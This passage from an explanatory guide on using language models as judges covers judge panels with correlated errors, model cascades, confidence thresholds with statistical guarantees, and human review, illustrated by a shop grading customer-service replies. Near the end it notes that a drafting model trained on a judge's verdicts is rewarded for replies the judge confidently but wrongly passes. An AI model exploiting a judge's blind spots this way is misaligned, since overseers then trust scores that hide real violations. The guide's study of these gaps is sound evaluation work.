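Measuring how divided customers are takes many more labels. If 60% of customers would accept a reply, three randomly chosen customers would all accept it 22% of the time, and the shop might wrongly conclude that everyone likes it. Estimating the share to within 10 points would take nearly 100 people for each reply. Disagreement can also come from tired graders or a vague criterion, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell these apart from a real difference in taste. The shop can't ask 100 people about every apology, but it can let its three graders mark a reply as "could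 go either way" and calculate the judge's error rates on the remaining replies.

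## Adding more models: panels, cascades and shared errors

If one judge makes too many mistakes, the shop can add others. In a panel, several judges grade the same criterion and a rule such as majority voting combines their verdicts. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything, and a stronger, more expensive judge regrades the cases where the first has low confidence. A cascade can also end with a person, but the ones here use only models. Both designs improve accuracy only if the models make different mistakes.

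### What a vote can fix

Suppose three judges each give the correct verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Nine such judges would reach 98%. But if the three judges always err on the same criteria, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. If they behave as a single judge on 40% of criteria and independently on the rest, the majority is right 85.8% of the time.

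The voting rule also determines which errors the panel removes. The table uses three copies of the shop's judge from the first calibration table. Their errors are independent except in the last row.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Majority of three | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Satisfied only if all three agree | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Either rule, if the three always err together | 0.95 | 0.60 |

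Majority voting nearly eliminates false alarms but still misses 35% of violations, because each judge catches only slightly more than half of them. Requiring all three judges to pass a criterion cuts the misses to 6% but fails 14% of the criteria that the reply satisfies. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this stricter rule to database code, accepting a query only when every judge does.

### The case for three small judges

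Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies, which voted on whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
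| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. On Natural Questions, though, GPT-4 did poorly partly because of the prompt. Its kappa rose to 0.725 when the researchers added an instruction not to overthink.

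The panel did little better than its best member, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. But the best member changed from one dataset to another, so a team without human labels would not have known which to choose. When the judges scored several models' answers to harder questions, the gap between the panel's scores and people's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A more consistent gap matters for ranking models. However, the judges had reference answers, so the results may not carry over to grading tone.

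### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies are supposed to make different errors when used as a panel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

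Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate model may therefore make the vote less useful, because the judges would share more errors.

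Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company. For the shop, this means that the judges on a panel can share errors with the model that wrote the draft, as well as with each other.

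### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed shared errors as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 1 if they always err on the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

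The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two related tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never be wrong. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that most people rejected.

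*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the experiment to 32 judges and still found only about two effective votes. It also improved on small panels made up of the most accurate models. Replacing one or two strong judges that duplicated each other with weaker ones that made different errors raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But choosing a panel this way requires human labels to measure the accuracy of each possible panel.

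A panel worth few independent votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they beat each judge alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A shop adding a judge should therefore try a different family before a different prompt.

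Extra votes don't enlarge the sample of responses, either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating ten judges' verdicts on 100 pairs of responses as 1,000 independent observations, because this makes a difference between models look more certain than it is. In its main test, ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, even when they were unanimous.

A panel's vote doesn't remove a bias that its models share, just as repeated runs of one judge don't remove that judge's bias. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded models' diagnoses of hospital patients and was consistently stricter than panels of experts. The researchers corrected for this by calibrating the panel on 300 expert scores.

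### How a cascade saves money

A cascade uses a cheap judge first and calls a stronger, more expensive one only when the cheap judge's confidence is low. Suppose the cheap judge grades 1,000 criteria and its confidence is high on 700, so the stronger judge grades the other 300. If the cheap judge costs 1% as much per criterion as the stronger one, the cascade costs 31% of what the stronger judge would cost alone.

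The cascade's accuracy depends on the 700 verdicts that the cheap judge keeps. If the two judges would disagree on 20 of them, with the cheap judge right on 12 and the stronger judge right on 8, the cascade gets four more criteria right than the stronger judge would, a gain of 0.4 points. Criteria that both judges get wrong don't affect this comparison, and no threshold can correct them. A cascade can therefore be much cheaper than its stronger judge and slightly more accurate, but a large gain in accuracy requires a cheap judge that is often confidently right where the stronger one is wrong.

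### Decision models as the cheap judge

Jev, the decision model introduced earlier, seems well suited to the cheap stage. Its probabilities indicate how confident it is, and because it writes no reasoning, its mistakes might differ from those of language models that write out theirs.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on their 5,003 human-labelled items from nine sets of material. Each item pairs a text with a criterion. The three inexpensive language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also tested a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. Decider was clearly more accurate than a language model in 8 of 27 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 5. The language models cost 32 to 357 times as much.

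To look for shared errors, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets with graded scales. The three language models each judged these 84 items, giving 252 verdicts. Of these, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

If every judge is too harsh, they will often agree by chance, so the researchers estimated how much agreement to expect. They counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same human grade. If the errors were otherwise independent, 50.3% of the verdicts would have matched Jev's. For the Decider, the expected figure was 47.9%, but 86.5% of the verdicts matched.

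Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why such different models err together. The missing grading conventions mentioned earlier are one possible cause, but the judges may also have learned the same habits in training. The Decider's training code, for example, uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of its data. On the learner essays, however, the Decider's confident errors were no more likely than expected to match the language models' verdicts. In one set-up, it gave the human grade 51.0% of the time, almost as often as a human rater did. Its developers have disclosed nothing that explains that result.

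### What cascades gained

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to work out how cascades would have performed. They compared the cascades with the most accurate single judge on each set, which could be a language model or the decision model.

When they chose the threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the largest average gain with Jev first was 1.5 points. On six of the nine sets, the cascade did worse than the best single judge. When they instead chose ideal thresholds using the same labels that scored the result, the largest gain from a cascade with an inexpensive fallback was 2.7 points, with the language models set to reason at length. With more expensive models from the same three companies as fallbacks, the largest gain over the best judge at either price was 1.7 points.

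Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points with inexpensive fallbacks. This was partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so passing its uncertain verdicts to another judge could add little.

On seven of the nine sets, a Jev-first cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost. On the same material, the middle verdict of a panel of judges never beat the most accurate single judge by more than chance could explain.

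### Jev with GPT-6 behind it

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev with a much stronger fallback, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It first compared the two judges directly, mostly on pairs of responses in which one was better.

| Material | Items | Jev | GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 1,500 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers checked against evidence (HaluEval) | 3,000 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
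| Final answers checked against a reference | 150 | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Hard questions with a right answer (JudgeBench) | 350 | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Pairs whose worse answer is more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 3,000 | 76.6% | 90.1% |

Jev kept up with GPT-6, at 0.36% of the price, when the verdict was evident from the text. It fell behind when the verdict required reasoning, as in mathematics, code and logic, or when the worse answer was more elaborately written.

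In the cascade, Li and colleagues had Jev judge each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. If the average for the preferred answer was at least 0.9, they kept Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing that verdict. They chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 separate pairs before testing it on the first three rows below.

| Test | Passed to GPT-6 | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
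| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Both | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| Two new sets, 570 pairs | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The shop should expect worse results on difficult material than the combined result suggests, because 83% of the pairs come from RewardBench, where Jev was already as good as GPT-6. On the two new sets, which the researchers chose because Jev was weak on them, the cascade kept GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

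A threshold that works for one pair of judges can fail for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues now recommend labelling about 100 items from the actual workload and choosing the lowest threshold at which a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss is no more than two points. In simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. They used this method for the two new sets, and it produced thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

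### Confident verdicts on prose without a reference

A cascade also fails if the cheap judge's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses that people had labelled for invented facts, with no source document to check them against. The judges agreed with the labels only slightly more often than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Average confidence |
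| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

Jev's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have picked out its errors. On 400 summaries that came with their source documents, the three judges agreed with the labels 69% to 70% of the time. The two samples also differed in content and in how people had labelled them, so the missing source documents may not explain the whole difference. GPT-6 was not included in this test.

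These questions were factual, but the shop's tone criteria also have no reference answer, so a confidence of 0.95 that a reply "does not grovel" could be just as uninformative. The shop can check this on its calibration set by comparing the judge's accuracy on its most and least confident tone verdicts.

### Why the two Jev studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues, like Rao and Callison-Burch, conclude that a cascade can't repair errors its judges share and that its main benefit is lower cost. Li and colleagues report a gain over GPT-6, while Rao and Callison-Burch find little or no gain, partly because the two groups use different standards of comparison. Li and colleagues compare the cascade with its own fallback, not with the best single judge.

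Their data also allow the stricter comparison. On 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.0%. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 gave 90.2%, which is above GPT-6 alone but below GPT-5.6 Sol. Passing them to GPT-5.6 Sol gave 91.2%, 0.1 points above the best single judge, for roughly a third of that judge's fee. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar result.

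The fallbacks and the tasks also differed. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors, because the questions have right answers that a stronger model can work out. Rao and Callison-Burch used no flagship model as a fallback, and most of their criteria asked for a grade on a scale. More reasoning may not improve those grades if the judge doesn't know the raters' conventions. The shop's tone criteria are closer to their criteria than to JudgeBench's questions.

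Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the labels. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 HaluEval answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, and in 24 cases the evidence did not support the original label. In Rao and Callison-Burch's sample, 72 of Jev's most confident errors came from sets with several human raters. The raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of these, but human disagreement can't explain the other ten.

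The shop can check for shared errors before paying for another model. Its current judge passed 80 violations in the first calibration table, so the shop could run the new judge on the same criteria and count how many of those 80 it catches. If it catches only five, neither a vote nor a cascade will help much with missed violations, however accurate the new judge is overall. If it catches 50, the shop should also check how confident the first judge was about those 50, because a cascade would never send the new judge the ones the first judge was confident about.

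## Choosing which verdicts a person reviews

When adding another model won't catch the missed violations, people have to find them, and the shop can't pay someone to reread everything. If a person checks only the failed criteria before the shop discards a reply, they will correct wrong rejections but find no missed violations. In the first calibration table, the judge failed 160 of 1,000 criteria. A person who rereads those will overturn 40 wrong rejections, which raises sensitivity from 0.95 to 1. Specificity stays at 0.60 because all 80 missed violations are among the 840 criteria the judge passed, where about one in ten is a missed violation.

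### Five ways to spend about 160 reviews

The table compares this plan with four others, assuming that the reviewer is always right.

| What the person reviews | Reviews | Wrong rejections corrected | Missed violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All failures | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| A random sample of all verdicts | 160 | 6 | 13 |
| The least confident verdicts, if they are three times as likely to be wrong as the rest | 160 | 15 | 29 |
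| Disagreements with a second, equally accurate judge whose errors are independent | 172 | 38 | 48 |
| Every verdict on one high-stakes criterion, if the judge errs on it at its average rate | 160 | 6 | 13 |

Reviewing the replies that the judge failed makes sense when a wrong rejection creates a lot of extra work, for example if the shop has to write a new reply by hand. It doesn't catch bad replies that the judge passed, so customers still receive those.

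A random sample finds few errors, but it can be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong without assuming where its errors are. For *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), two experts reviewed 60 randomly chosen turns from customer-support conversations, half of them short and half long. The judge agreed with them on 84% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the criterion. With only 60 turns, the true rate for the criterion with 84% agreement could easily be anywhere from 73% to 91%.

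The row for disagreements assumes that the two judges make errors independently. Under that assumption, disagreements look like the best use of the reviewer's time, since the first judge is wrong in half of them. If the second judge instead repeated the first judge's verdict on half of the criteria, there would be 86 disagreements, and reviewing them would find only 24 missed violations.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, two judges (a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5) graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. The labels matched DeepSeek's verdict in about three-fifths of the disagreements and, after weighting the two groups by their size, in 91.4% of all cases. Those figures imply that about 60% of DeepSeek's errors were in cases where Claude had given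 the same verdict, so a review of only the disagreements would have missed them.

Reviewing every verdict on a high-stakes criterion removes all the errors on that criterion, though in this example it finds no more errors than a random sample. The shop might choose its rule about inviting upset customers to spend money. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with people, requires less review because it only samples "protected actions". It samples them as a separate group so that more common events don't crowd them out. Two people label each sampled item independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

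The low-confidence row is the least supported because its factor of three is invented. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, reviewing low-confidence verdicts finds no more errors than reviewing a random sample. The policy also doesn't specify how low the judge's confidence must be before a person reviews the verdict.

### Setting a threshold with human labels

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, answered that question with what they call selective evaluation. The judge's verdict counts only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and human labels determine the threshold. Their judges chose the better of two responses, but the procedure is easy to restate for verdicts on a criterion:

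1. Measure the judge's confidence. Show it a few past verdicts by one person and ask it to predict that person's verdict on the new case. Repeat this with examples from other people, and average the probabilities.
2. Have people label a calibration set, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each item. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which the judge's error rate is still acceptable, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
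4. Accept new verdicts at or above the threshold. Pass the others to a stronger judge with its own threshold, or to nobody, in which case the system abstains.

They call the first step "simulated annotators". With N people and verdict y on case x, the confidence is:

c(x) = the larger, over the possible verdicts y, of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from person j)

For the shop, the judge might see five of Ana's past verdicts on grovelling, then five of Ben's, then five of Chloe's. If it predicts that Ana and Ben would pass the reply and Chloe would fail it, its confidence is low.

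Simulated annotators work better than asking the judge to state its confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 0.215. Simulated annotators reduced that gap to 0.095. The gap was still only 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating people. Real labels helped more on TL;DR, a set of summaries, where the gap was 0.079 with random labels and 0.039 with real ones.

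The guarantee has two parts. For a threshold λ chosen as described below,

P(verdict matches the human label | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. The user picks both numbers. α is the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that breaks the promise.

### A small example

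Suppose people label 500 of the shop's verdicts and find 60 errors, the same 12% as in the first calibration table. The shop sets both α and δ to 0.10. For each threshold, let n be the number of verdicts it accepts and k the number of those that are wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is:

R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n verdicts if each is wrong with probability R. The bound is the highest true error rate at which a result this good would still occur 10% of the time.

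| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| None | 500 | 60 | 12.0% | 14.1% |

The search starts at the strictest threshold and moves down until the bound exceeds 10%, which happens at 0.85, so the shop keeps 0.90. At that threshold it accepts 40% of the verdicts and sends the other 60% to a stronger judge or a person. If the shop had looked only at the observed error, it would have chosen 0.80 and accepted twice as many verdicts, with a fair chance that more than 10% of future accepted verdicts would be wrong.

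Strict targets need a lot of labels. Even if the judge makes no errors, the shop needs 22 accepted verdicts to certify an error rate of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%.

A system can also meet a target for overall agreement without reducing the shop's main problem, missed violations. In the first calibration table, 760 of the judge's 840 passes were right, so a system that accepted every pass and sent every failure to a person would have 90.5% agreement on its accepted verdicts and still let through all 80 missed violations. The shop should set a separate threshold for passes, with α as the maximum share of accepted passes that are violations, and make α much lower than 10%.

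### How often the promise held

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo as judges, in that order. They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration items that the earlier judges had not accepted, and divided δ among the three. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration sets and a δ of 0.10, so at least 90% of runs should have met the target.

| Test | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
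| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 had to judge every comparison, it agreed with people on about 78% of those in Chatbot Arena and 63% of those in Auto-J, which also allows ties. On TL;DR, choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error alone gave similar coverage (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

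The drawback is that 37% to 57% of the comparisons received no verdict. Jung and colleagues did not have people judge those cases, so their results show how reliable the accepted verdicts are, but not how well a judge and a reviewer do together.

The savings also depend on what the system is compared with. Compared with one plain GPT-4 verdict per item, the three-judge system cost 2.85 times as much with five simulated annotators and 0.66 times as much with one. Using one instead of five reduced coverage on Chatbot Arena only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so the shop could probably start with one.

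To see what kind of case the system declined to judge, the researchers collected labels from three to five people for each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the more popular answer in the cases it judged, compared with 82% in the cases it declined. The declined cases were therefore harder for people too, and a reviewer who receives them will spend part of the day on questions that other reviewers would answer differently.

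### SCOPE and the choice of guarantee

Later methods change either the measure of confidence or the rule for the threshold, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, change both. Their judge compares two responses in both orders. If p̄ is the average probability it gives to the first response winning, its uncertainty is:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The uncertainty is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split. A judge that gives a response a 95% chance in both orders has an uncertainty of 0.20. If it gives 95% in one order and 35% in the other, the average is 65% and the uncertainty is 0.65, so a strong preference for one position raises the uncertainty.

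SCOPE's rule allows a threshold only if the accepted verdicts contain at most αn − 1 errors, where n is the number of verdicts accepted. In the shop's example, accepting 400 verdicts allows 39 errors, and there are 38. The rule would therefore accept 80% of the verdicts, twice the coverage of Jung and colleagues' rule on the same labels.

SCOPE can accept more verdicts because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate at or below 10% on average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can produce an error rate above 10%. The other rule limits how often that happens, so a shop that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year should prefer it.

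The table shows SCOPE's coverage with a 10% error target for the smallest and largest of four judges.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 93.5% |

The average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all of these cases. With a 5% target, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 1.8% for the smaller judge and 7.2% for the larger one. Current judges are more accurate, so more of their verdicts would presumably be accepted, but a very low error target can still leave almost all verdicts for people to review.

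SCOPE also needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and Badshah and colleagues leave verdicts on single responses to future work.

### When higher confidence doesn't mean fewer errors

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that a judge's verdicts don't always become more accurate as its confidence rises, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to rank verdicts that match people's choices above those that don't. The network's input is how the judge's probabilities change with different sets of examples. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each kind of material.

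They then tested the guarantee again with newer judges (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B in turn), a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 0.10. The figures are the share of runs that met the target.

| Test | Simulated annotators | Learned ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The learned ranking raises coverage by 2 to 6 points on all four sets, but on two of them neither method reaches the promised 90%. With a different trio of judges, neither method reaches it on any set.

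Poorly ordered confidence scores, the cause Jin and colleagues give, can't fully explain the shortfall. The search stops at the first threshold that fails, so poor ordering should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Part of the shortfall may come from measuring agreement on a limited test sample, where the measured rate can fall below 85% even if the true rate is slightly above it. Whatever the cause, the shop should check a new threshold on labelled verdicts it didn't use to set that threshold.

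Higher confidence is a less reliable sign of agreement when a judge has to pick the best of many drafts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared agreement rates at 20 confidence thresholds. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the higher threshold had the lower agreement rate in 14% of threshold pairs with 5 drafts and 34% with 20. They propose choosing a shortlist first and then applying the threshold within it. If each stage is guaranteed to be right 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 81%.

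### Looking something up before asking a person

Sometimes a judge is unsure only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that uses two confidence thresholds for such cases, and tests it on answers to factual questions. If the judge's confidence passes the first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict only if the judge's confidence passes the second threshold.

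When Qwen3-8B judged answers to Natural Questions with a 20% error target, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82%. On HotpotQA, it raised a Llama judge's coverage from 40% to 85%. But searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and with a 5% error target no combination of judge and test had more than 21% coverage.

The paper says that the system flags the remaining cases for human review, but according to a footnote, nobody reviewed them and the researchers left them out. A small Qwen model produced the labels in the main results by comparing each answer with a reference, so the error rates describe agreement with that model rather than with human judgment.

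The shop could use the same idea without the web, by having a program fetch the order record when the judge is unsure about a refund deadline.

### Doubt that a label can reduce

A judge's verdict may also be uncertain because people disagree, as they did on many of the comparisons that Jung and colleagues' system left unjudged. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this disagreement from uncertainty about what people think. Another label reduces only the second kind of uncertainty.

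The method has the judge predict how people's verdicts would divide, and treats the prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. It then adds any real labels. The uncertainty about the next label divides into:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

H is entropy, the measure SCOPE uses. The current estimate of how people divide is m, the true division is p, and the next label is y. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among people, and I(y; p) is how much we would learn about p from the next label.

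Suppose the judge predicts an even split on grovelling for two replies, and its prediction counts as five labels. Nobody has labelled reply A, while ten people have labelled reply B and split five to five. The estimate is 50/50 for both, so their total uncertainty is the same, and a policy of reviewing the most uncertain cases would rank them equally. But under Lail's formula for the value of a label, (1 − Σm²)/(total labels + 1)², the next label is worth 0.5/6² = 0.014 for reply A and 0.5/16² = 0.002 for reply B, so a reviewer's time is about seven times as useful on A.

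Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Lail compared different rules for choosing a tenth of the pairs to receive another label. The table shows how much each rule reduced the total error in the estimates of how opinion was divided.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
| --- | --- |
| Most ignorance, I(y; p) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
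| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Sending people the cases the judge was least sure of did no better here than choosing cases at random. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty nearly doubled the benefit, but so did choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. Lail had planned a different main comparison, between the formula for the value of a label and total uncertainty. The formula's advantage was inconclusive (4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4). The sentence pairs were also about equally familiar to the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the test could not show whether the method picks out unfamiliar cases.

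The judge's stated confidence was also misleading in a second experiment, where it predicted the rolls of loaded dice from descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when a description contained no useful information. When the description nearly revealed the answer, its confidence was 15, even though its predictions were almost perfect.

The distinction matters less if the shop's owner has the final say, because a reply her staff disagree about may be the one she should see.

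### What a threshold can't catch

The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose four-fifths of the accepted verdicts concern facts and 4% of those are wrong, while the rest concern tone and 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.2%, within the 10% target, even though the tone verdicts are poor. Setting a separate threshold for each criterion avoids this, but every criterion then needs its own labels.

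If people review only the verdicts below a confidence threshold, they never see the judge's confident errors. With the threshold of 0.90 from the small example, a team that grades 10,000 criteria a month would accept about 4,000 verdicts without review, and about 240 of them would be wrong. Other judges may share these errors, as they often shared Jev's, so the only way to find them is to review a random sample of accepted verdicts. Reviewing 100 a month would find about six errors, and a sudden rise in that number would show that the threshold no longer works.

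The threshold can stop working when the drafting model changes. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on some Chatbot Arena chatbots and applying them to others. With a target of 85%, coverage fell from 63% to 55%, but 91% of runs still met the target. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the results had changed, and the error rates stayed below their targets.

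Both are mild changes, since the questions and the standard for a good answer stayed the same. If the shop decides that store credit now counts as inviting a customer to spend money, some of its old labels become wrong, and the judge may be just as confident as before. A new judge may also give a confidence of 0.9 where the old one gave 0.7. Training the drafting model on the judge's verdicts is even riskier, because it rewards replies that the judge passes with confidence, including those it should have failed. After any of these changes, the shop needs to label a new calibration set before it relies on the threshold again.

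## How reviewers work with a judge's verdict

New labels are useful only if reviewers decide for themselves. Suppose the shop asks Ana to review this draft: "I'm sorry your present arrived broken. Send it back with the attached label and we'll refund you within five days. If you'd like to choose something else, our full range is online." The criterion is that the reply doesn't invite an upset customer to spend money. The judge passed the draft because the last sentence "only mentions an option".

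Ana needs the same material as the judge, and the shop has to decide whether and when she sees the judge's verdict. If she sees it first, she may consider whether the judge's reason is acceptable instead of whether the reply invites the customer to spend money.

### What suggestions do to subjective labels

People's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a paper on judges that see earlier scores, describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

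Reviewers are more tempted to rely on a judge's verdict because it is often right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of model suggestions with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as text or already highlighted on the form.

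| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

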